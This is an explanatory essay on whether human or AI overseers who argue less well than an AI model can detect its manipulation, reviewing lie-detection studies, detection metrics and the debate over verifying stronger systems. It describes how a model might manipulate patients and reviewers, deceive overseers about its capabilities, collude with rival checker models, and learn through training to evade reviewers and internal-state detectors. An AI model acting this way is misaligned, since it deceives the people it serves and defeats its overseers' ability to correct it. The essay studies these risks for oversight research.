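# Whether overseers less persuasive than an AI can detect its manipulation

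## What detecting manipulation means and why skill might matter

AI oversight means checking whether an AI system behaves acceptably. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, often has little evidence besides what the system has written. Some systems now argue more convincingly than the people who check them, so those people have to judge arguments they could not have made themselves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade.

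Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to talk patients through their treatment options, and a nurse reviews the transcripts. In one, a man who was against an operation comes round to it in twenty minutes, and the nurse has to decide whether he got fair advice. She puts her doubts to the model, which answers each of them better than she can press it, and by the end she is inclined to agree. By arguing with the model, she has become a target, meaning a person an AI is trying to influence, as the patient was. The advice may have been good, or the model may have manipulated them both. Can she tell which, given that she could never have argued that well herself?

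### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. The fair kind is usually called rational persuasion. The persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and the target is persuaded only if those reasons survive scrutiny. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often by staying hidden. Deception is causing, or trying to cause, a belief that the communicator thinks is false. The definition that *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) quotes as the common one adds that the attempt must be deliberate but need not succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is still deception, while an honest mistake is not. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of persuasion.

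Manipulation is hard to define. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines its online form as covert influence on a person's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how that person decides. Covertness matters because a target who cannot see an influence cannot weigh it. But the philosopher Robert Noggle points out in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) that people also call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, though these are easy to notice. A defender of the covertness condition can reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in has merely acted on a bad reason or, if it was impossible to resist, has been coerced.

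Noggle sorts most of the rival accounts of manipulation into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and he finds problems with each. Read strictly, bypassing reason covers little beyond subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but a loose reading includes dressing up for a job interview. Trickery means getting someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a misplaced fear or too much attention to a side issue. That describes what Iago does to Othello but not a teenager who nags for a phone, while pressure describes the teenager but not Iago. The distinction matters to an overseer because nagging and threats are visible in the transcript, while good trickery may leave nothing that looks wrong. If a gap in skill affects detection at all, it should affect the detection of trickery.

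A manipulator doesn't have to say anything false. Noggle cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, though both statements give the same fact. Suppose a hospital's AI model gives the survival figure because it makes patients more likely to agree. Philosophers disagree about whether such framing is manipulative, and those who defend it say that a doctor has to put one figure first. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. On this view, the model's reason for choosing the survival figure makes the statement manipulative, and that reason doesn't appear in the transcript.

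Strong persuasion can also be fair. Suppose the patient had refused because he thought recovery took a year. The model shows him records in which most patients were back at work in six weeks, gives both the death rate and the survival rate, and tells him which patients did worse. He reverses his decision. His beliefs have changed as much as a manipulator could have wanted, but he could have checked every step.

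So the nurse can learn little about whether the model manipulated the patient from the size of the change or the result of the operation. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. They hold that every act of manipulation causes process harm, because it subverts the target's own deliberation, but that it causes outcome harm only if it works and the result is bad for the target. The nurse is judging the process, so a model that tricked a patient into an operation manipulated him even if the operation did him good.

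Words like "deliberate" fit people better than software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sets out four axes for calling a system manipulative: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Looking at incentives is useful when intent is unclear. For example, a recommender system can have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged, whether or not any engineer intended it.

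### Noticing, recognising and resisting

A patient trying to detect manipulation while talking with an AI faces a different task from a nurse reading the transcript a week later, and a result on one task does not carry over to the other.

Noticing means spotting an influence while under it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose books through a search page or a chatbot that steered them towards sponsored titles, and then identified the products they thought the system had promoted. Where the system did no more than place the sponsored titles well, about 3% of the products that people identified were in fact sponsored. Where the chatbot also argued for those titles and a label disclosed the sponsorship, the figure rose to 35%. (It is the share of people's guesses that were right, which is not the same as the share of sponsored titles that they caught.)

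Manipulation should be easier to recognise afterwards, in a transcript, than during the conversation, because the reader can take her time, reread, and is not the one being manipulated. But reading transcripts has its own difficulties. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to steer people towards harmful choices with tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority. Two of the researchers then independently labelled 100 of its replies. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.35 and 0.49, even though they knew the list of tactics and knew that the chatbot was manipulative. A language model that classified the same replies hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

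Resisting manipulation means that one's beliefs or choices do not move, and people can resist it when someone else recognises it for them. Smith and colleagues had their chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and their interface showed that tactic to 238 of the 488 participants as tags beneath the messages. The beliefs of the people who saw the tags shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden goal. The tags gave them access to the chatbot's plan without changing their own skill.

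In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), one type of warning made people more resistant to manipulation without detectably helping them notice it. The experiment added manipulative turns to conversations about trip planning and a work presentation, and tested four warning designs on 150 people. Only plain warnings at the moment of the manipulation worked, cutting the rate at which people followed the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Yet the median participant in every group, warned or not, flagged none of the manipulative turns. Because 80% of people flagged nothing, the experiment had little chance of showing a link between noticing and resisting, so it is weak evidence that the two are independent. It is still a good reason not to use compliance as a measure of detection.

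### Three competences and the equal-skill claim

The model may outmatch the nurse in persuasive skill, knowledge of the subject or general ability. Persuasive skill is the ability to influence people, for example by deciding how to frame a choice, when to reassure them and which fear to raise. Knowledge of the subject lets her notice that a recovery time is wrong, or that the model never mentioned a milder treatment. General ability means being able to follow a long argument in any field and find the step that fails. An experienced nurse may know a lot about recovery times even if she argues badly.

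There is some evidence that these three competences do not always go together. Wright and colleagues had 51 people lie to each other and judge each other's statements. IQ did not correlate with skill in either role, although only 31 of them took the IQ test, few enough to miss a moderate correlation. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments in which the factual richness of a model's replies contributed more to its persuasiveness than the model's scale did. If that holds generally, an overseer of such a model mostly needs a way to check facts, and rhetorical skill would help her less. A small language model that judges a large one will usually lag in all three competences, so a failure alone does not show which gap caused it.

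The equal-skill claim is about persuasive skill and has two forms. The strong form holds that comparable skill is necessary, so an overseer cannot reliably recognise manipulation more skilful than she could produce herself. The weak form holds only that skill helps, so that of two overseers with the same knowledge, ability and tools, the better persuader will catch more. A correlation between lying well and catching liars supports only the weak form. One solid case of a poor persuader who reliably detects manipulation, by whatever means, would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Testing the strong form therefore requires a numerical threshold for "reliably".

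### How to score a detector

Scoring a judge requires ground truth, an independently known correct label for each case. In a lying experiment, the researchers have it because they told each speaker whether to lie. A hit is a lie that the judge calls a lie, and a false alarm is a truth that the judge calls a lie. The false-positive rate is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. These terms depend on which case is labeled "positive" by convention, so they mean something else in a study where the correct answer is the positive case.

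An overseer who catches every case of manipulation may still be unable to tell manipulative transcripts from honest ones, since a nurse who marks every transcript as manipulative would also catch every case. According to *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, research on misinformation has the same problem, because some studies test only whether people spot false items and so can't distinguish better judgment from general suspicion. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people on inoculation, a form of training that exposes people to manipulative techniques in advance. People became better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious in general.

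Raw accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, takes false alarms into account but still misleads because it depends on the mix of cases. If only 10% of statements are lies, a judge who says "lie" to 60% of lies and 50% of truths is right 51% of the time. A judge who says "true" to everything is right 90% of the time, despite having no ability to tell lies from truths.

| Share of statements that are lies | Accuracy of the judge who tries | Accuracy of the judge who always says "true" |
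|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 51% | 90% |
| 1% | 50.1% | 99% |

Where lies are rare, the judge who does nothing wins easily.

Psychologists get round this with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on noisy evidence. The theory assumes that every statement gives the judge some impression of dishonesty, stronger on average for lies, and that the impressions from lies and from truths form two overlapping bell curves, in the simplest version of equal width. The judge sets a threshold and calls everything above it a lie. A more suspicious judge has a lower threshold, which brings more hits and more false alarms together, while the distance between the centres of the curves stays where it was. That distance, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime):

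d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. For the judge who tries, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is about 0.25, whatever the mix of lies and truths. That is a poor score, because curves a quarter of a standard deviation apart share about 90% of their area. Wright and colleagues measured roughly the same average, 0.24, in their volunteers. A separate measure, C, describes the judge's leaning and is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. Here it is −0.13, a slight lean towards calling things lies.

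Even with equal numbers of both kinds of case, accuracy can rank one person above another who is equally good at telling them apart. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly classifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, so their overall accuracy is 74%. Both distinguish old faces from new equally well, with a d′ of 2.0, but the second is more willing to call a face old.

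Many automatic detectors give each case a score instead of a verdict, which leaves the threshold to the user. Researchers usually measure their performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that the detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, a d′ of 0.25 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57, and a d′ of 2.0 to about 0.92.

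A detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. On the same assumptions, a detector that catches 90% of manipulative transcripts with a 5% false-positive rate has an AUROC of about 0.98. If one transcript in a thousand is manipulative, that detector raises about 55 false alarms for every true one, and the nurse will soon stop reading them.

No formula can correct for wrong labels, and manipulation is harder to label than deception. An experimenter can tell a speaker to lie, or can know which answer to a question is wrong. Nobody has a comparable answer key for manipulation in ordinary text, and the two annotators who labelled 100 replies could not agree on them. Much of the evidence on weak overseers therefore concerns lies and wrong answers, which are easier to score. An overseer who catches those may still miss a true survival figure that the model chose for its effect.

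## The dispute over judging work one could not produce

The equal-skill claim is part of a wider dispute in AI safety over whether people can check work they could not have done themselves. If they usually can, the nurse has a fair chance of catching manipulation by a model that argues better than she does. The dispute was at first mostly about plans, designs and software, and those early arguments apply only partly to persuasion.

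### Why people might be unable to vet a stronger mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people in most fields, would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. Several of these reasons concern whether people could check what the AI proposes. A system that outperforms people in some field considers options that never occur to them, so they cannot work through its alternatives themselves. They also cannot tell what a proposal will do by reading it, because nobody fully understands the world it would act on. Accepting only proposals that people fully understand would defeat the purpose of using the system, which is that it knows things they don't. Yudkowsky argues that if people could work out every effect of its plan beforehand, the system would be much weaker than they are in that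 field.

Yudkowsky also argues that a system that understands its own situation can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them, including about how capable it is. A reviewer's approval then proves little, because the system can also get it by fooling the reviewer. People also understand their own minds poorly, so a system could trick them in ways they would not understand even if they could see everything it did. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. That person could study the design and still not know why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of. He grants that a superintelligence might not beat a person at tic-tac-toe, but human minds are far more complex than that game.

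Some of this matters less for persuasion. The nurse is judging the process, so she does not have to predict how the operation will turn out. She can see that the model left out a milder treatment without foreseeing any consequences. A medieval observer who cannot explain how an air conditioner works can still feel the cold air. The only comparable result the nurse can observe is that the patient changed his mind, which fair persuasion can also cause.

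Yudkowsky is also writing about systems far beyond human ability, and he accepts that confining an AI can work if it is relatively weak. His view therefore allows that an overseer might succeed against a model that only slightly outmatches them, which the strong form of the equal-skill claim rules out.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied the same year that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. People who could not build a graphics chip can run one and see how well it performs. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one.

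The plainest examples come from mathematics and puzzles. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the result. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which people can quickly try out. The puzzles are easier to check than to solve because the solver has to search through a huge number of candidates, while the checker tests only one. Checking a sudoku, for example, only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

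One example from AI research dates from 2026, when Anthropic had AI agents devise ways to correct faults such as deception in a language model. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. People could establish this without matching the agents' ingenuity, because benchmarks measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed. The method also held up in a separate audit of the model's conduct in conversation, and on a model 4.5 times larger. The comparison depends on the quality of those tests, however, and no comparable benchmark exists for whether a patient got fair advice.

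Christiano suggests that even someone who only wants buyers to think a chip is useful will usually end up making a useful one, because a convincing fake is harder to build. Persuasion sometimes works the same way, since the easiest way to convince a patient to have a worthwhile operation may be to give him the reasons. But if the operation is a bad idea, there are few good reasons to give, and a model that has to convince him anyway must rely mostly on unfair means.

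### Why easier does not mean easy

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that people draw their intuition that checking is easier than solving from problems where checking is easy. Complexity theorists use the name NP for, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most of them believe that some NP problems are very hard to solve, so for those problems checking would be far easier than solving. But because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, this doesn't show that checking is easier in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

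An overseer can defend herself simply by refusing whatever she cannot judge. If she asks for a program that halts and gets one whose behaviour is unclear, she can send it back and ask for a plainer one. The nurse could likewise reject any transcript she can't follow. Refusing protects an overseer against work that looks doubtful, but not against flawed work that seems obviously fine, which is what an adversary will look for.

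Formally, checking a yes-or-no answer is never harder than finding it, since the checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer herself. This does not help an overseer weaker than the model, because she cannot work out the answer herself.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) thinks that if he researched a random item in his house in depth, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would usually find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. For instance, an awkwardly placed screen makes him bend his neck without noticing, and he later has to work out why it hurts. Buyers do not know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. Commenters replied that anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable more easily than they can make one, and that checking can be easier than producing even when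 it is not easy. Wentworth agreed that many properties are easy to check, but answered that oversight fails if even one property that people's survival depends on is hard to check.

Neither side has measured much. Wentworth says his view is testable but would take a lot of resources to test, and Christiano's examples come from the few fields he has worked in.

Both sides could be right. Suppose skill ran along a single scale, and a manipulative argument took a skill of 90 to produce and 60 to detect. An overseer with a skill of 70 would catch it although she couldn't have written it, so the strong form of the equal-skill claim, that detecting manipulation takes as much skill as producing it, would be false. If the next model's argument took 130 to produce and 85 to detect, she would miss it, even though detection would still take less skill than production. So even if checking is always easier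 than producing, an overseer can't tell from that alone whether she can detect a model's manipulation. She would also need to know how fast the skill required for detection rises with the model's skill, which researchers have begun to measure in games.

### What makes a piece of work easy to check

A novice at chess can confirm a forced checkmate that she would never have found. If a grandmaster claims mate in two and the opponent has 30 legal replies, she needs to see a mating move for each reply, and she can use the rules to check that each final position is mate. She can't check a rook sacrifice this way if its purpose is to create pressure twenty moves later. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, the next twenty moves by each side could be played in about 10⁵⁹ ways. The grandmaster did not examine them all either, but relied on judgment that she lacks. She can still watch a few hundred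 games in which he makes such sacrifices and count how many he wins.

A mathematical proof is more like the checkmate, since a reader can test each line against the ones before it. But readers can miss errors. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone refuted it, even though he had not been trying to hide the mistake. Software can check every line of a formal proof, but it can't check that the theorem says what people meant. Wentworth gives the example of a proof that a particular refrigerator is best for him. He could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. A proof that the patient received fair advice would raise the same problem, because someone would have to judge whether it defined "fair" correctly.

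Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is therefore most hopeful about research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, worry about the rest. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgment of it is also systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because it is hard to say exactly what makes an answer right, but people do it reliably. Recognising manipulation is also fuzzy, as the disagreement between Smith and colleagues' two annotators suggests, but disagreement alone does not show that people err in a consistent direction.

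### When the work acts on the checker

The product of two primes is the same however persuasively someone presents them. A fixed test V gives the result V(x) on a piece of work x, and x has no effect on V. But when a nurse reads a persuasive transcript, it may change what she believes about the operation, or what she counts as fair, before she reaches a verdict. Her verdict is then Vₓ(x), where Vₓ is her judgment after reading x, so a manipulator who can change her standards doesn't need to hide anything from her.

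Manipulation is a worse problem for a checker than a hidden defect. If she spends longer examining a chair or a proof, she has more chances to find what is wrong with it. A longer conversation with a manipulative model also gives her more chances to notice the manipulation, but it gives the model more chances to influence her.

A model can adapt to its checkers without anyone intending it to. Developers often train models on human ratings, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a batch of transcripts contains 80 crude manipulations, of which a reviewer catches 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which she catches 10%. She catches 74 of the 100. If training removes exactly the ones she caught, the next batch contains 8 crude manipulations and 18 subtle ones. She catches about 9 of those 26, or 35%, though her skill has not changed.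 The model has improved, but by less than it seems to her, because the number of manipulations she finds has fallen from 74 to 9 while the actual number has fallen from 100 to 26.

The overseer can avoid some of this because she isn't necessarily the target. The model aimed its arguments at a man who feared a long recovery, and they may have little effect on a nurse who doesn't share that fear. She can also refuse to discuss her doubts with the model, or work from a colleague's list of its factual claims without reading its prose. This protection weakens if the model's developers train it on her verdicts, because it then adapts to her too.

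She also does not have to trust her intuition. A checklist can require the death rate beside the survival rate and a mention of every standard treatment, and persuasive wording does not change whether an answer meets those requirements. But a model can satisfy the checklist and still defeat its purpose, for instance by mentioning the milder treatment in a clause that the patient is unlikely to notice. A checklist also covers only the tricks its author thought of, and Yudkowsky expects a stronger mind to find others.

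People can sometimes redesign a task to make it easier to check. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike mentions handwritten signatures, which are easier to produce than to authenticate. An audience member pointed out that anyone can verify a digital signature, although only someone with the secret key can make one. Cryptographers did this by changing what counts as a signature. A hospital could similarly require a source for every figure in the medical advice it accepts, which would make false claims easier to catch, but not slanted ones.

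### What could stand in for persuasive skill

The simplest substitute is independent evidence. To check a claim by the model that most patients are back at work in six weeks, the nurse can read the hospital's records, which takes no skill at argument. The records must come from a source the model cannot influence and must cover the claims that persuaded the patient. Checking whether those claims are true will not expose a survival figure that is accurate but misleading. To catch that, she would need a list, drawn up beforehand, of everything a patient in his position should hear, so that she could see what the model left out.

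A rival advocate, usually a second model that argues against the first, could look for faults in the advice on the nurse's behalf. Leike observes that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but can much more easily decide whether something is a bug once another model has pointed to it. The rival has to be capable enough to find the fault, and the nurse has to be able to check its objection. The rival also has to lose when the advice was fair, because otherwise it could mislead her too. Jurors hear both sides and still convict innocent people, which is a reason for caution. Experiments test how often debate between models helps a weaker judge do better.

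The rival AI must also try to win. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced AIs could collude against the people who made them compete, with the checker approving a design in return for a share of the designer's gains. Present models may fail together even without such a bargain, because two models with similar training could have the same blind spots.

Statistics over many conversations can reveal a pattern that no single transcript contains. Suppose the model quotes the survival figure alone in 70% of the conversations where it recommends an operation, and in 50% of those where it recommends against one. With 20 conversations of each kind, that gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so it could easily be luck. With 1,000 of each, it is about 9 times the standard error. The nurse therefore needs many comparable conversations and a feature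 that someone has thought to count. She also needs a comparison group that differs only in the model's goal, because patients it advises against surgery may differ in other ways. The hospital could create one by telling the model, in a random half of test conversations, that there are operating slots to fill.

Even a clear result would show that the model slants its advice in general, but not whether it slanted the advice it gave this man. And if the model manipulated only a handful of patients, the averages would hardly change.

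More evidence helps less when all of it has the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but share one assumption, so that treating them as independent makes people overconfident. Ten checks that each miss a manipulation 20% of the time will all miss it in about one case in ten million if their errors are independent. If their only errors come from a shared assumption that fails 20% of the time, they will all miss it in one case in five.

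Access to the model's internals might show why the model chose the survival figure, which the nurse can't learn from any transcript. A method for reading internals, such as a linear probe, would have to recover the kind of plan that Smith and colleagues' tags displayed, but without the model's cooperation. It would also have to distinguish an intention to mislead from mere talk about misleading, and researchers would have to validate it on cases where they already knew the answer. Yudkowsky warns that penalising a model in training for the bad thoughts a detector finds encourages both better thoughts and bad thoughts that the detector can't find. Developers would therefore have to keep the detector out of training or have a separate way to tell which of the two they were getting.

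## Whether good liars are good lie detectors

If manipulating people and recognising manipulation take the same skill, good liars should also be good at catching liars. Anyone who hires a former fraudster to catch other fraudsters is relying on that assumption. Lying is only one form of manipulation, but it is easier to score than the others.

### The DeceIT experiments

Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, put 51 people into groups of five or six strangers to play the Deceptive Interaction Task, or DeceIT. Each player first filled in a survey of their opinions on ten topics, such as whether to ban smoking in all public places. The players then took turns drawing a card with one of these topics and an instruction to lie or tell the truth about their view. The speaker talked for about 20 seconds, and everyone else marked the statement as true or false. Half of each player's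 statements were lies, but the researchers did not draw attention to this. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50, so players had a reason to try in both roles.

Each player received two scores, both in d′, which measures how well a judge separates lies from truths. The receiver score was the player's own d′ when judging the others. The sender score was the d′ that the others achieved when judging that player, so good liars had low sender scores. The correlation between the two scores was −0.348, which means that players who were better at detecting lies also tended to be better at lying.

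Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, repeated the game with 75 people in groups of five. Each player told one truth and one lie on each of eight topics and judged the 64 statements made by the other four. This time the correlation was −0.471, although the average judge was right only 51.5% of the time, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Both results can hold because a correlation depends on how people compare with one another, not on their average accuracy.

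Neither correlation is very strong. If both skills follow bell curves, the better liar of two randomly chosen players would also be the better judge about 61% of the time in the first experiment and 66% in the second, where 50% would mean no link. The first result is also imprecise. With a sample of 51, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.08 to −0.57. Wright and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.006 for this result, which fits a test for a link in the predicted direction only. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.012. Even that p-value probably overstates the evidence, because members of a group scored each other, so their results are not independent. The second experiment was larger, which makes it unlikely that luck explains both results.

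Nobody knows what the two skills have in common. Neither empathy nor IQ correlated with either of them. One possible link is timing. Players in the first experiment took an average of 6.5 seconds to begin a lie and 4.6 seconds to begin a truth. In both experiments, better liars tended to show a smaller difference, though in the first this was only a trend. Wright and colleagues suggest that judges used the delay as a cue and that good liars controlled it. Someone who knows that a pause gives liars away can use this both to lie and to detect lies, but a person could also learn about the cue from a book without learning to lie.

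Some traits may help people lie without helping them detect lies. In the second experiment, people who thought lying more acceptable were somewhat better liars (r = −0.245 with the sender score) but no better as judges (r = −0.022 with the receiver score). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested 20 correlations between traits and performance, and about one in 20 would be expected to pass the standard significance threshold by chance. Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which many people associate with skilful deceit, did not predict either skill.

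### Judges who hardly differ

Two earlier studies, from 1979 and 1986, had found no link between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies, though Wright and colleagues note that the correlation in the second was close to significant. Neither study involved live interaction, and Wright and colleagues suggest that the skill shared by both tasks works best face to face. That may be right, but judges have no turn to ask questions in DeceIT, the procedure they describe, so it differs from video mostly in having a live audience.

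A more serious difficulty is that people classify only about 54% of statements correctly on average, according to the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, who pooled the results of earlier lie-detection experiments. A review of this research by Wright and colleagues puts accuracy at roughly 65% for truths and 40% for lies. Truth bias, the tendency to believe what one hears, could explain most of that difference. People call about 60–65% of statements true, and someone who did this at random would get 60–65% of the truths right and only 35–40% of the lies. A nurse with the usual bias would pass most manipulative transcripts, and suspicion alone would not help her tell them from honest ones.

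Bond and DePaulo also examined how much people differ as judges and as speakers, using 247 samples with 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers. Judges' accuracy varied no more than expected by chance. Speakers varied much more in how easy they were to judge, and most of all in credibility, meaning how often others believed them whether or not they were lying.

Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, looked for differences between judges that earlier experiments might have missed. They cite evidence that people with aphasia, a language impairment, detect lies better than other people, which suggests that words can distract a judge. If so, a poor talker might have an advantage as an overseer. The researchers therefore played 12 recordings of Germans, seven of them lying, to Australian students who did not understand German. The students were right 45.4% of the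 time, significantly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 117 native German speakers each judged up to 54 recordings. They were right 55.7% of the time on the 18 recordings that everyone judged. In both experiments, the differences between judges' scores were almost entirely noise, while the speakers differed greatly in how easy they were to judge. Of the German judges, 82% were wrong about one recording and only about 10% were wrong about another.

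This does not show that people differ greatly in their skill at lying. Only one speaker in the first experiment recorded both a lie and a truth, so someone with an honest manner would seem easy to judge if recorded telling the truth and hard to judge if recorded lying. DeceIT avoids this problem because every player both lies and tells the truth.

Law and colleagues also checked whether judges who were good at recognising truths were good at recognising lies, as a general ability would imply. The correlation was 0.18 in the first experiment and −0.14 in the second, and Bond and DePaulo had found −0.09. But truth bias can hide a modest ability in this test, because a trusting judge gets more truths right and more lies wrong, which lowers the correlation.

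If judges hardly differ, a correlation of 0.47 between judging and lying is surprising. Any test score is partly luck, and its reliability is the share of the variation between people that is not luck. Luck in one score cannot predict luck in another, so it weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

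Even if the two skills were identical, the observed correlation could not be expected to exceed the square root.

| Source of the reliabilities | Judging | Detectability of speakers | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Law and colleagues, students who knew no German | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Law and colleagues, native German speakers | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

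Ignoring the sign, the DeceIT correlations were 0.35 and 0.47. On any of these estimates, the 0.47 would require a true correlation above 1, which is impossible.

Part of the answer could be that DeceIT collected more judgments per person. Reliability rises with the number of judgments because luck averages out. By the standard formula, a reliability of 0.15 over 12 recordings becomes about 0.48 over 64 judgments, which is high enough to allow a correlation of 0.47. But a reliability of 0.03 over 18 recordings rises to only 0.10 over 64 judgments, which is too low to allow that correlation.

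The DeceIT judges' accuracy also varied more than guessing would explain. With 64 guesses each, the standard deviation should have been about 6.3 percentage points, and it was 9.4. Ability probably doesn't account for the whole excess, because with an average so near 50%, about four in ten players would then have to be reliably worse than chance, mistaking lies for truths and truths for lies. Each player judged only four others, so it is more likely that some were grouped with people who were misleading, such as honest speakers who seemed shifty. This would not by itself create a correlation between lying and judging, but it means that the judges differ less in ability than their scores do. A correlation may exist but be smaller than the second experiment suggests.

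### Too little to see

Judges could do badly because they look for the wrong signs of lying or because there are few signs to see. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared these explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. A judge cannot observe honesty directly, so she infers it from cues such as hesitation. The model separates the strength of the cues, meaning how well the best combination of them predicts lying, from how closely the judge's use of them matches that best combination. For a judge who applies her own rule consistently, a simplified version is:

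accuracy = strength of cues × match

All three terms are correlations. Suppose the best use of the cues correlates 0.3 with lying and a judge's match is 0.9. Her accuracy is their product, 0.27, which means she gets about 61% of verdicts right, assuming normal distributions. Perfect training would raise her match to 1 and her share of correct verdicts to 62%. Doubling the strength of the cues without training her would raise that share to 74%.

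Real judges seem to be in a similar position. One of the four meta-analyses in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* covers 66 cues in 153 samples. People suspected speakers of lying mainly when the speakers seemed incompetent (r = 0.59) or ambivalent (r = 0.49), while eye contact, which people say they rely on, mattered little (r = −0.15). The cues that made people suspect lying were largely the ones that accompanied it. The two sets had correlations of 0.59 and 0.72, and the lens analysis itself showed a very strong match between them. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that they fail mainly because the cues are weak.

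If that is right, being more persuasive would do little to help human judges, because an expert liar watching the same speaker would have little more to go on than anyone else. The cues people use are also poorly suited to judging a language model, which can sound competent and confident when it is wrong.

The DeceIT results fit this explanation only partly. In the second experiment, truths lasted 21.8 seconds on average and lies 16.7. Someone who timed the statements and called every short one a lie could have been right up to about 70% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the judges. The 70% is an overestimate because it assumes that single statements vary no more than the players' averages, when in fact they vary more. Still, the judges may have missed a cue that anyone with a stopwatch could have measured, however bad they were at lying. The cue would probably stop working once liars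 knew about it, because they could talk for longer.

### Replications and the effect of practice

In 2013, Wright and colleagues noted that no other laboratory had tested their first result. A Romanian group has since tested it. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Andreea Turi and colleagues ran DeceIT with 60 people from the general community and 80 inmates of a maximum-security prison. In the community group, better liars were again better judges, though the researchers described the link as not particularly strong. They found no significant link among the prisoners.

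The small sample probably doesn't explain the prison result. With 80 people, the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the first DeceIT experiment. The prisoners were less accurate judges than the community group, and those who scored higher on deceitfulness, manipulation and aggression were less accurate still. Prisoners with repeated convictions did slightly better than other prisoners. The link therefore has some independent support in ordinary groups, but it may not hold for every kind of liar.

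Frequent deceivers can even be easier to deceive. *You can't bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)* (Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang, 2021) reports three studies, with 826 people in all, on bullshitting, which roughly means talking without much concern for the truth. People who said they often bullshitted to impress or persuade others were more susceptible to several kinds of misleading information. The association remained when the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and analytic thinking.

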